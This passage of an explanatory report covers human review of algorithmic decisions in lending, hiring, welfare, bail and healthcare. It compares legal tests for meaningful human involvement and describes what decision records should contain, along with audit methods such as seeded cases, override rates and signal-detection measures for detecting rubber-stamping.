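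- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

An investigator looking at a loan refused in 2026 can't treat a missing log as a breach of these duties. But the GDPR already applies, and it requires organisations to be able to show that they follow its principles.

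### California's definition

California has written a definition of human involvement into its privacy regulations. Rijo reports that the state approved its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in September 2025 and that businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, when a business uses a system's output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

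- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The manager's review of the red-labelled candidates in the ICO's example probably wouldn't count as human involvement under this definition either. The manager had authority and may have understood the colours, but only glanced at the red label instead of analysing the candidate's answers. The California rules won't cover many bank and hospital decisions, regardless of human involvement, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and medical privacy laws already cover.

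### Which tests a deployer can pass on paper

The UK has a much weaker test for its intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim would probably have passed this test, because they had the opportunity to reject the recommendation.

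| Test | Most useful evidence | Is paperwork enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, no token review | What the reviewer examined and could change in this case | No |
| SCHUFA, "draws strongly" | How often the lender departs from the score | No |
| UK, meaningful human involvement | What the reviewer did before the decision took effect, with what authority and training | No |
| UK intelligence services, an opportunity to influence | A procedure and a screen that let someone intervene | Nearly |
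| EU AI Act, oversight and logs | Design documents, a working override, training records, stored logs | For some duties |
| California, human involvement | Training and authority, and signs of analysis in this case | For training and authority only |

Paperwork (policies, job descriptions and training certificates) can show that a reviewer was allowed to disagree and had learned how, but not that the reviewer considered a particular person's case, which the UK and California tests both require. The AI Act mostly regulates how organisations design and staff oversight, so a bank could meet its duties under the Act even if an officer approved one applicant's refusal without considering the case.

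The SCHUFA test is unusual because an authority can apply it using only the scores and the outcomes, without knowing anything about an individual officer's work. This evidence shows how much the lender relied on the score, but it does not show whether anyone read the file.

These tests determine what the organisation owed the person affected. Negligence by the reviewer or anyone else is a separate question, covered by the rules used in malpractice cases and other claims. If a rejection is found to be solely automated, the employer is responsible for the data protection breach, but the manager may still be at fault for ignoring the training.

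### The incentive to claim a human decided

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review in UK data protection law. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law can also require organisations to carry it out. The first role gives organisations a reason to say that a person decided. If regulators accept this, the organisation doesn't have to provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

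Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants. Reading each application for ten minutes would take about 333 hours. If the employer openly let the system decide, and 100 rejected applicants asked for a ten-minute human review, the reviews would take about 17 hours. If a manager spent five seconds on each application and the employer called this human involvement, the reviews would take less than three hours and the employer would not have to tell anyone about an automated decision. The third option is the fastest, but on the ICO's reading it is unlawful.

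The UK reform has reduced the incentive for honest employers, since the second option is now widely available and costs far less than the first. The incentive is stronger in the EU, where an organisation that admits to automating a decision needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and none applied to KSV1870.

Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* says that many organisations claimed to include human review, but that review was often superficial or uneven, and applicants didn't know automated decisions were part of the process. People who don't know that a system rejected them are unlikely to challenge an organisation's claim that a human reviewed the decision.

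False claims of human involvement could also distort official statistics. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. That inference is hard to reconcile with the ICO's own recruitment findings, in which employers used the same term for systems that were really making the decisions. The 1% figure is therefore better evidence of how businesses describe their systems than of how they use them.

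Claiming human involvement also affects who is blamed later. An employer that tells the regulator "our hiring manager makes every decision" has named the person responsible for the next wrongful rejection. If the manager had five seconds for each candidate, the employer has avoided the safeguards and left the manager to answer for a decision the system made. An investigator should therefore compare what the organisation told the regulator about its reviewers with the time and authority it gave them.

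## What a decision record should contain

An investigator needs evidence from the day of the decision to check a claim that a person made it. A decision record is everything the deployer stored about one decision: the recommendation, what the reviewer saw and did, when, and why. Legally required logs cover only part of this.

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission web forum, Thokozile Phiri asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, what the clinician had seen, which version of the model was running, and whether the clinician could still have intervened. Royce Priem replies that later paperwork can't recover some of these facts because they exist only at the moment of decision. These are practitioners' opinions, and Phiri and at least one other contributor were promoting their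 own recording methods.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. The court data didn't show whether anyone had told the judge the defendant's risk level. Albright estimated from patterns across thousands of cases that judges had used the risk level about 80% of the time before a change in the law, but an investigator with a single case can't make that kind of estimate.

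### What each field can prove

| Field | What it can help prove | What it can't prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and model version | What the system proposed, and which version to test for the error | That the reviewer noticed the recommendation |
| What was on the screen | Which facts and warnings the reviewer could see without searching | That the reviewer looked at them |
| Evidence opened | Whether a document was ever in front of the reviewer | That the reviewer read or understood it |
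| Active time | That there was too little time to read the file | That a long session involved any thought |
| Independent first judgment | Whether the reviewer's decision changed after the recommendation appeared | That the first judgment was careful |
| Final decision | What the reviewer chose, and when it took effect | Why they chose it |
| Reason | What the reviewer was willing to state at the time | That this was the real reason |
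| Information the model lacked | That the reviewer considered something the system couldn't | That the information was true or relevant |
| Caseload that day | How much time the deployer allowed per case | That the reviewer rushed this one |
| Authority to override | Which options were open, and who could reverse them | That using them carried no penalty |
| Later outcome | How the decision turned out | Whether it was reasonable when made |

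A deployer can store the version of the screen layout and the values displayed instead of a picture of every screen, as long as someone has checked that the two together reproduce the original.

The record should give the time spent before the recommendation and the time spent after it separately, because a single figure is easy to misread. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 participants made a diagnosis, heard an AI system confirm or contradict it, and then made a final decision. That last step took an average of 2.7 seconds when the AI agreed and 6.0 seconds when it disagreed. A log that started only when the recommendation appeared would make participants whose diagnosis the AI confirmed look careless, although they had already thought about the case. Cigna's 1.2 seconds, by contrast, covered the whole case.

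Decision records often lack a field for information the model didn't have, and collecting that information afterwards can be laborious. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, the researchers had to collect details from case reports, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address or aggravating circumstances. Even then, the judge may not have used every fact in the report. A note written on the day of the decision would be better evidence of what the judge considered. The Chinese loan officers' notes were likewise most useful when they contained facts the system didn't have.

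The deployer should add the later outcome as a separate, dated entry and leave the original record unchanged. An investigator should read that entry last, because an error looks more obvious to someone who already knows about the harm.

### One case, two records

In this invented example, a caseworker decides whether a tenant should keep receiving housing benefit.

| Field | Bare record | Full record |
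| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | – | Stop benefit, income above limit, 91% confidence, model version 4.2 |
| Screen | – | Monthly income of £2,310 with no breakdown, and an icon for one unread letter |
| Evidence opened | – | February bank statement. Letter not opened |
| Active time | – | 3 min 10 s before the recommendation, 40 s after |
| First judgment | – | Continue benefit |
| Final decision | Approved, 12 March 2026, 15:42 | Stop benefit, 12 March 2026, 15:42, effective 19 March |
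| Reason | – | "Missed a second payment of £860. Looks like wages." |
| Information the model lacked | – | None entered |
| Caseload | – | 61st of 96 cases in a 7.5-hour shift |
| Authority | – | Could stop, continue or pause for documents without a manager's approval |
| Later outcome | – | Tenant won appeal on 30 April. The £860 was a refunded deposit, as the letter explained |

The bare record shows an investigator only that someone using the caseworker's account approved something. The full record shows that the caseworker looked at the bank statement, reached the right answer, and changed it after seeing the recommendation, so rubber-stamping is unlikely.

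The unopened letter counts against the caseworker, who could also have paused the case. But a manager set the caseload at 96 cases a shift, which left less than five minutes for each. The system treated a refund as income, which raises questions about the work of the developer and of whoever tested the system before the council used it. Someone reading a record containing only the word "approved" would not know to ask about any of this.

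### First judgments on every case or on a sample

An independent first judgment is the decision a reviewer records before seeing the AI's recommendation. It helps distinguish a reviewer who agreed with the system from one who deferred to it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells both with and without AI, then calculated how much their own view and the AI's advice influenced the final estimate. Without time pressure, the pathologist's own view had a weight of 0.57 and the advice 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The advice pulled estimates towards the AI's figure whether this made them better or worse, an effect known as anchoring.

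Recording a person's first judgment helps measure this influence but doesn't necessarily prevent it. All the physicians in the CORA experiment answered before seeing CORA's answer, yet some switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one. Some people may also stick too firmly to their first answer. *Man and machine* cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, though that figure doesn't show how often they should have changed them.

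A related design gives a rough idea of the extra time involved. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared people who received recommendations with people who used a "hypothesis-driven" tool, designed to support the user's own reasoning. Decisions took 28.9 seconds with recommendations and 48.5 seconds with the hypothesis-driven tool, a difference that would add up to about 33 minutes over 100 cases. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants who received recommendations came to accept weaker evidence before deciding that something was present, while those with the hypothesis-driven tool did not differ significantly from a control group.

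Asking reviewers to record a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation is easier to justify as a way to gather evidence than as a way to improve accuracy. Reviewers also have a reason to want this record, because mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's answer.

Suppose a caseworker handles 60 cases a day, and recording a first judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation takes two minutes. Doing this for every case would take two hours a day. Doing it for a random tenth of cases would take 12 minutes and still produce more than 1,300 first judgments a year, enough to estimate how often recommendations change the caseworker's mind. But if a tenant complains about a decision, there is only a one in ten chance that its record contains a first judgment. The caseworker may also read more carefully when no recommendation is on the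 screen, so the sample may make their everyday work look better than it is.

How often to record a person's judgment before they see the AI's recommendation depends on the harm a single error could do. A hospital deciding whether to withdraw a treatment has good reason to record it every time, while a bank reviewing small credit limits can record it for a sample of cases. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) suggests asking for a prior decision when the task isn't urgent. In an urgent case, such as a possible brain bleed flagged by an AI system, hiding the flag until a radiologist gives an opinion could delay treatment.

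The same document recommends that organisations checking only a sample of automated decisions should check more of them where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. That advice works for first judgments too. The software should choose the cases, because a reviewer could pick the easy ones. It should also store each case's chance of selection so that an auditor can correct the averages for the uneven sampling.

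### Which reasons to ask for

Reason codes are quick to enter and easy to count, while free text can capture reasons that nobody anticipated. Both failed in the hospital logs, which contained irrelevant codes and strings of random letters. A reasonable compromise is a short list of codes written for each type of recommendation, an optional comment, and a link to the document that most influenced the decision. An investigator can check that link against the file in a minute. This proposal is based on how the hospital lists failed, so a deployer should try it on a small scale first.

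The Home Office asks caseworkers using IPIC for a reason only when they override a recommendation, which makes disagreeing take more work than agreeing. If an explanation takes one minute, a caseworker who doubts 15 recommendations a day can save 15 minutes by accepting them anyway.

Requiring a reason for every decision makes accepting and overriding take the same amount of writing, but a reviewer who has to write 60 explanations a day will probably repeat the same sentence. A deployer could instead pick a random fifth of cases and ask "Which fact in this file matters most?" before the accept and override buttons become active. The reviewer would still have the same amount to write whatever they decide. Anyone who overrides should still be able to add an explanation, since it may protect them later.

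### Recommendations as cover

Kentucky's bail reform shows how strongly a recommendation can influence people who already have the information it is based on. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), calculated by a points system. The judge then decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to be released.

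A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of defendants. Officers still calculated the risk levels the same way. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Albright tested two theories. The first is that a recommendation matters only for the prediction it conveys, in which case this recommendation should have changed nothing, because the risk levels were already available. The second is that it also reduces the consequences a judge faces for some mistakes, which should have made release without money bail more common at low and moderate risk.

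Release without money bail rose from 31% to 46%, an increase of about half, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Release also rose by about 15 percentage points among people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose risk level would have given the judge no new information.

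Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release reduces the blame a judge faces if the release turns out to be a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can point to the legislature that made it.

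The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Judges may have complied because the legislature asked them to, or because accepting the recommendation spared them from giving a reason. Either motive would increase agreement with the recommendation without adding information about the defendant.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses the same incentive mathematically. In its model, an error has worse consequences for decision-makers if they departed from the recommendation, for example because departures trigger audits, so they follow recommendations more often. If the consequences of departing from one kind of recommendation get worse, the model implies that the system should generally give that recommendation less often. A hospital whose doctors are afraid to dismiss a "high risk" flag might therefore reserve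 the flag for cases with stronger evidence.

Public attention seems to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate at which released defendants missed court or were rearrested hardly changed, so the increased agreement had little visible benefit.

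Office workers can feel pressure to accept an AI recommendation when their decisions are recorded, just as radiologists can when they disagree with a stored AI warning. Managers can counter this by reviewing acceptances that led to harm as closely as overrides that did, and by also reviewing overrides that turned out well.

### Expecting to explain a decision

Recording can also make people more careful, particularly if they expect to explain how they decided. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in a combat simulation. Students made more errors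 when their automated aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80%, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

The result with professional pilots was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots are also accountable for their flying every day, so the experiment may have added little accountability.

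Wilkins tested whether accountability still works when no authority figure is present. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins notes that most experiments on accountability have been short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A caseworker may stop thinking about a log that has run in the background for three years.

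Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know who the audience will be. A deployer could apply this by telling reviewers in advance that a colleague from another team will pick a few cases each month and ask them how they decided. The cases should include acceptances, or the interviews will become another penalty for overriding.

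Performance targets can defeat the purpose of a decision record. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and generated debt notices. According to the European Union document, staff were formally responsible for reviewing these notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

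| Form of logging | Where it probably pushes reviewers | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for overrides only | Towards accepting | Moderate: supported by theory and consistent with Kentucky, but not isolated there |
| Scrutiny only of overrides that went wrong | Towards accepting | Moderate: supported by theory and by the judges facing re-election |
| Case counts tied to targets | Towards speed | Moderate: Robodebt, a single case with several causes |
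| Independent first judgment | Towards the reviewer's own view | Weak: many people still follow wrong advice |
| Announced interviews about random cases | Towards checking | Mixed: helped students, no clear effect on pilots |

### How records fail

A manager who finds "Reviewed and agreed" in 400 records learns nothing about the individual decisions. Removing empty options like this from the menu would help, since the hospital logs were more informative when doctors chose a specific reason that wasn't their default. The best reasons are ones an investigator can verify, such as a promise to order a blood test.

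Reasons written by AI are harder to deal with because a language model can write a fluent, accurate justification from a file the reviewer never opened, and it may mention exactly the facts an auditor hopes to see. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, one contributor expects organisations to use AI agents to record the context of decisions and check compliance. Another, Mototsugu Shiraki, answers that such software can verify that a step took place but can't supply a reviewer's reasoning if nobody recorded it.

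If a deployer lets reviewers use AI to draft reasons, it should store the draft and the reviewer's changes, and label the text as AI-written. It should also ask the reviewer to write a few words about their reasons before any AI text appears. The deployer could then briefly interview the reviewer about a random case to check whether they can explain the decision without the draft. These precautions are common sense, but they have not been tested.

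A reviewer can accidentally inflate the recorded time, for instance by leaving a file open during lunch. Software can stop counting after a few minutes without scrolling or typing, but a radiologist may study an image for longer than that without touching the mouse. Storing both the total time and the active time is safer, and they should be used mainly to identify reviews that were too short. A time of nine seconds shows that the reviewer didn't read a 40-page file, but a time of 20 minutes is only weak evidence that they did. If a deployer sets a minimum time per case, reviewers can meet it by waiting.

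Some deployers may keep records mainly to protect themselves. A log with the reviewer's name, a click and a ticked box marked "I have considered all the evidence" makes it easy to blame the reviewer but is little help in examining the deployer. Under Robodebt, such a log would have identified the staff who processed the notices, while the targets would have been recorded elsewhere. The European Union document also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. An investigator therefore needs the instructions and targets in force at the time as well as the reviewer's reasons.

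The software should fill in the caseload, model version and available options automatically, and managers should not be able to edit them later. Reviewers should be able to see their own records and add notes such as "could not open the bank statements today". The deployer should replace the ticked box with a log of the documents the reviewer opened, which is harder to fake and takes the reviewer no time.

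A full decision record also contains a lot of information about the person who made the decision. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed or find out who overrides most often. The European Union document warns that people can exercise real control only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. A caseworker who thinks the record will be used against them has a reason to accept recommendations and write as little as possible.

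A deployer can limit the monitoring of staff by recording only what happened to the case. The record should show that the caseworker opened a bank statement at 15:36, but not include webcam images of their face or how often they left their desk. The deployer should also restrict access to investigators and auditors, and keep the records out of routine appraisals. Without the records, a manager may be slow to notice a reviewer who never opens a file. Random checks by someone outside the team could find such a reviewer without giving the manager a daily report on everyone else.

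## Testing a record for rubber-stamping

Even a full record of one decision seldom shows what the reviewer would have done given a different recommendation. An auditor with several hundred records can judge this much better, because some of the recommendations will have been wrong. Many auditors start with the override rate, which any system that logs clicks can produce.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

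Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. Every decision is yes or no, so overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right decision.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 35 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 15 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30% | 94% |
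| Right recommendations accepted | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Wrong final decisions | 30 | 94 |

If the office followed every recommendation, it would make 50 wrong decisions. Reviewer A's overrides reduce that to 30, and Reviewer B's raise it to 94. Overriding 50 cases at random would catch 2.5 errors on average, so Reviewer B's three catches are no better than chance. A manager who compared only their override rates would think the two reviewers were equally careful.

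A high override rate can be just as misleading. The car buyers in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues overrode about 30% of the AI's advice, six times the rate of either reviewer here. Yet they accepted 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at spotting bad advice.

How strongly an override rate of zero suggests rubber-stamping depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts 200 recommendations in a row from a system that errs 0.5% of the time. The chance that all 200 were right is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so there may have been no errors to catch. The auditor would need about 600 cases to have a 95% chance that at least one contained an error. If the system errs 5% of the time, 200 cases should contain about ten errors, and the chance of none is about 1 in 28,500, so a reviewer who accepted them all almost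 certainly let some errors through.

The auditor therefore needs an estimate of the system's error rate on this office's cases before drawing any conclusion from the override rate. The developer's published error rate may not apply, for example if the developer tested the system on simpler files.

### Acceptance should fall as recommendations get worse

Over many cases, a reviewer who exercises real judgment will accept correct recommendations more often than wrong ones. Reviewer A's acceptance rate is 68 percentage points higher for correct recommendations than for wrong ones, and Reviewer B's is about one point higher. This difference is much better evidence of whether a reviewer is exercising judgment than the reviewer's total number of overrides.

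However, a reviewer can accept wrong recommendations less often than right ones by looking only at the system's confidence score. If the screen shows the score, the reviewer might accept everything above 80% and override the rest. This would filter out some wrong recommendations because confidence scores are usually somewhat related to accuracy, but the reviewer would not be using any judgment of their own. The auditor can allow for this by comparing how often the reviewer accepted right and wrong recommendations with similar confidence scores.

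To measure the fall, the auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong. Complaints and appeals reveal some, but mostly those that reviewers accepted. A fair test needs wrong recommendations that the auditor can identify whether the reviewer accepted or overrode them.

### A technical fault at a child welfare hotline

Sometimes a software fault provides them. Green's example of staff who caught an algorithm's errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the family. When the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool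 labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

The county later found that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff had seen incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done in 11,802 cases.

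Staff chose to investigate 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The 66% includes the mislabelled cases, so the rate for correctly labelled ones must have been above 66%.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because after the visits social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. Staff showed no such skill with scores that were too high, except among the very highest.

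This is evidence that staff at a real workplace used their own judgment, without knowing that anyone would later study their decisions. It applies to the team as a whole, and some members may have followed every score. A "wrong" score here also means one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, and the correct calculation may not match the truth about the family. Some scores changed on recalculation because the county had learned more about the family since the call, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault.

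De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did well. Staff heard the calls themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led staff not to look at the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test any of these reasons, and they ask whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would do as well.

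A deployer that discovers a fault in its software can run the same comparison on its own staff. It needs the recommendation the reviewer saw, the corrected recommendation, and the reviewer's decision. If it overwrites the faulty output during the repair, it loses an unusually good way to test its reviewers.

### Experts and random samples

If there is no known fault, the deployer can ask experts to decide some of the cases again. The hospital studies did this mostly for overrides, and banks have tracked how overridden loans performed. Rubber-stamped decisions are acceptances, so the experts need to check some of those too.

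Experts can test a record efficiently by checking every override and a random sample of acceptances. They would agree with 35 of Reviewer A's 50 overrides but only three of Reviewer B's 50. In a sample of 200 of each reviewer's 950 acceptances, they would expect to find about three wrong ones for Reviewer A and ten for Reviewer B. Multiplying these counts by 4.75 (950/200) gives estimates close to the true totals of 15 and 47.

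Checking only overrides would make a reviewer look good if they made two excellent overrides a year and accepted everything else unread. A small sample of all decisions would include those accepted cases, but it can contain too few errors to assess one person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives 10% as an example of how many decision logs to audit in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a 10% sample of one reviewer's 1,000 cases would contain only about five wrong ones. That is too few to judge an individual, though sampling at the same rate may be enough to judge a team of 30.

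Experts should see the file as it was when the reviewer decided, and make their own decision before learning what the system recommended or what the reviewer did. Otherwise they may defer to the system too. At least two experts should decide some of the same cases independently. If they disagree in 10% of cases, they can't reliably identify the 5% of recommendations that are wrong, and the auditor may have to limit the test to clear errors.

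Sampling also comes too late for the people affected. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), on which the checklist is based, points out that the organisation has already acted on the sampled decisions, and that errors in the other cases may go unnoticed.

Random assignment of cases makes reviewers easier to compare. Suppose one caseworker overrides 12% of recommendations and a colleague overrides 2%. If a manager gives the first caseworker all the complicated files, that caseworker may override more because the system is wrong more often on those files. If the software assigns files at random, as it did at the Chinese lender, both caseworkers should see roughly the same share of wrong recommendations, so a large difference in override rates must come mainly from the caseworkers. The auditor still has to find out who is right more often.

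The deployer can also hide the recommendation in a random share of cases and compare the decisions reviewers make with and without it. This shows whether the recommendations improve the reviewers' decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes similar research on whether people make better decisions with AI than without it. To find out whether the reviewers improve on the recommendations, the deployer also has to score the recommendations as if nobody had reviewed them. By that measure, Reviewer B's office would do better if it accepted the recommendations without Reviewer B's review.

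### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case, placed among real work, whose recommendation is known to be wrong. Because the error is planted, the auditor doesn't have to wait for one or argue about whether it occurred. The EDPS's checklist recommends introducing such anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. *Human review*, guidance from the UK regulator ICO, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

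Suppose a reviewer catches none of 20 seeded errors. Someone who normally catches 14% of such errors would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true catch rate is below about 14%. At the same confidence level, missing all of 10 errors would only put the rate below 26%, while missing all of 60 would put it below 5%. Middling results leave a wider range, since a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

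Several misses are far more informative than one. If attentive reviewers do as badly as the car buyers, one accepted error raises a 50% suspicion of rubber-stamping to only about 62%, but accepting five errors out of five would raise it to about 92%. This assumes the errors are independent. Twenty copies of the same error are closer to a single test, because a reviewer who doesn't know about that kind of error will miss all of them.

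A seeded case must never harm anyone. The EDPS limits seeding to tests that don't affect individuals or make the staff's work worse. For a benefits office, the safest method is to build a file from closed cases, change the names and details, and have the software intercept the decision before it triggers a letter or payment. A hospital can show a radiologist an old scan with a wrong AI output, but only when no urgent patient is waiting. The deployer must also remove seeded cases from its statistics and any data it uses to train the system.

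Each file seeded with a wrong recommendation has to contain evidence of the error that a competent reviewer could find in the time available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and raises the question of whether the overseer can detect the relevant ones. A deployer can check this by giving each seeded file to several colleagues without the recommendation. If eight out of ten reach the right decision, a reviewer who misses the error after seeing the recommendation has probably relied on it too much. If only two do, the file is measuring the difficulty of the work rather than reliance on the recommendation.

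Seeded errors can also be too obvious to be a useful test. Almost anyone would notice a recommendation to pay housing benefit to a child of four, so catching it is little evidence of how carefully a reviewer checks ordinary cases. The best source of seeded errors is a list of mistakes the system has made.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. If a system errs in 0.5% of cases and the deployer adds seeded errors in another 1%, reviewers meet three times as many errors as before and may become more alert. Greater alertness is good for safety, but it may raise the measured catch rate above the rate before the test. Reviewers who suspect a test may also start overriding sound recommendations, so the auditor should compare their overrides in ordinary cases before and during the test.

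Deployers should tell staff that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are. A caseworker who discovers a secret test may reasonably feel tricked, and will be less willing to report problems. The results are more useful for improving a screen or reducing a caseload than for punishing someone, because when a whole team misses the same error, the cause is probably something its manager could fix.

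### Measures of reliance

Researchers have developed several measures of how well people use advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies, distinguishes these from two simpler figures, each reported by eight studies: the share of cases in which the person agreed with the AI, and the share in which the person switched after seeing its advice. Neither figure depends on whether the advice was right, so both have the same flaw as the override rate.

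Two better measures use an independent first judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

- Relative AI reliance uses cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance uses cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

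The physicians in the CORA experiment kept their right answer in 31 of 48 such cases, so their relative self-reliance was 65%.

Suppose a caseworker records 200 first judgments and the system disagrees with 30 of them. The system is right in 20 of these cases and the caseworker switches in 16, which gives a relative AI reliance of 80%. The system is wrong in the other ten and the caseworker keeps the original judgment in seven, which gives a relative self-reliance of 70%. Someone who always followed the system would score 100% and 0%, someone who always ignored it would score the reverse, and someone who tossed a coin would score about 50% on both. In all three cases the scores add up to about 100%, so the caseworker's total of 150% is evidence that they can tell good advice from bad.

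Both measures use only cases where the person and the system initially disagreed. They therefore leave out cases where both made the same mistake, which is when the applicant most needs someone to think again. A few cases can also change the result substantially. In this example, three of the 200 cases determine whether the caseworker's self-reliance is 70% or 100%.

When auditors know which recommendations were wrong but have no first judgments, they can use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. The calculation uses the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong statements the person corrects, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of right ones the person changes. Sensitivity, written d′, is:

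d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower ones negative. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, which gives 0.52 − (−2.15), or about 2.7. Reviewer B's rates of 6% and 4.9% give about 0.1, and zero would mean no ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If a reviewer catches all or none of the errors, z becomes infinite, so the paper recommends adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of errors. Zero hits out of 20 then counts as 0.5 out of 21.

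The theory also measures a person's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they act. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on their criterion. An expert may therefore be good at spotting errors and still be unwilling to act on a suspicion.

The right criterion depends on the stakes. In the two-reviewer example, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If a missed error and a needless override matter equally, a reviewer should override only on signs that are at least 19 times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If a missed error is 19 times as serious as a needless override, signs that are equally likely either way are enough. A doctor looking for a fatal drug interaction should therefore override many recommendations that turn out to be right. An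 auditor who counts those overrides as mistakes would be asking the doctor to take more risks.

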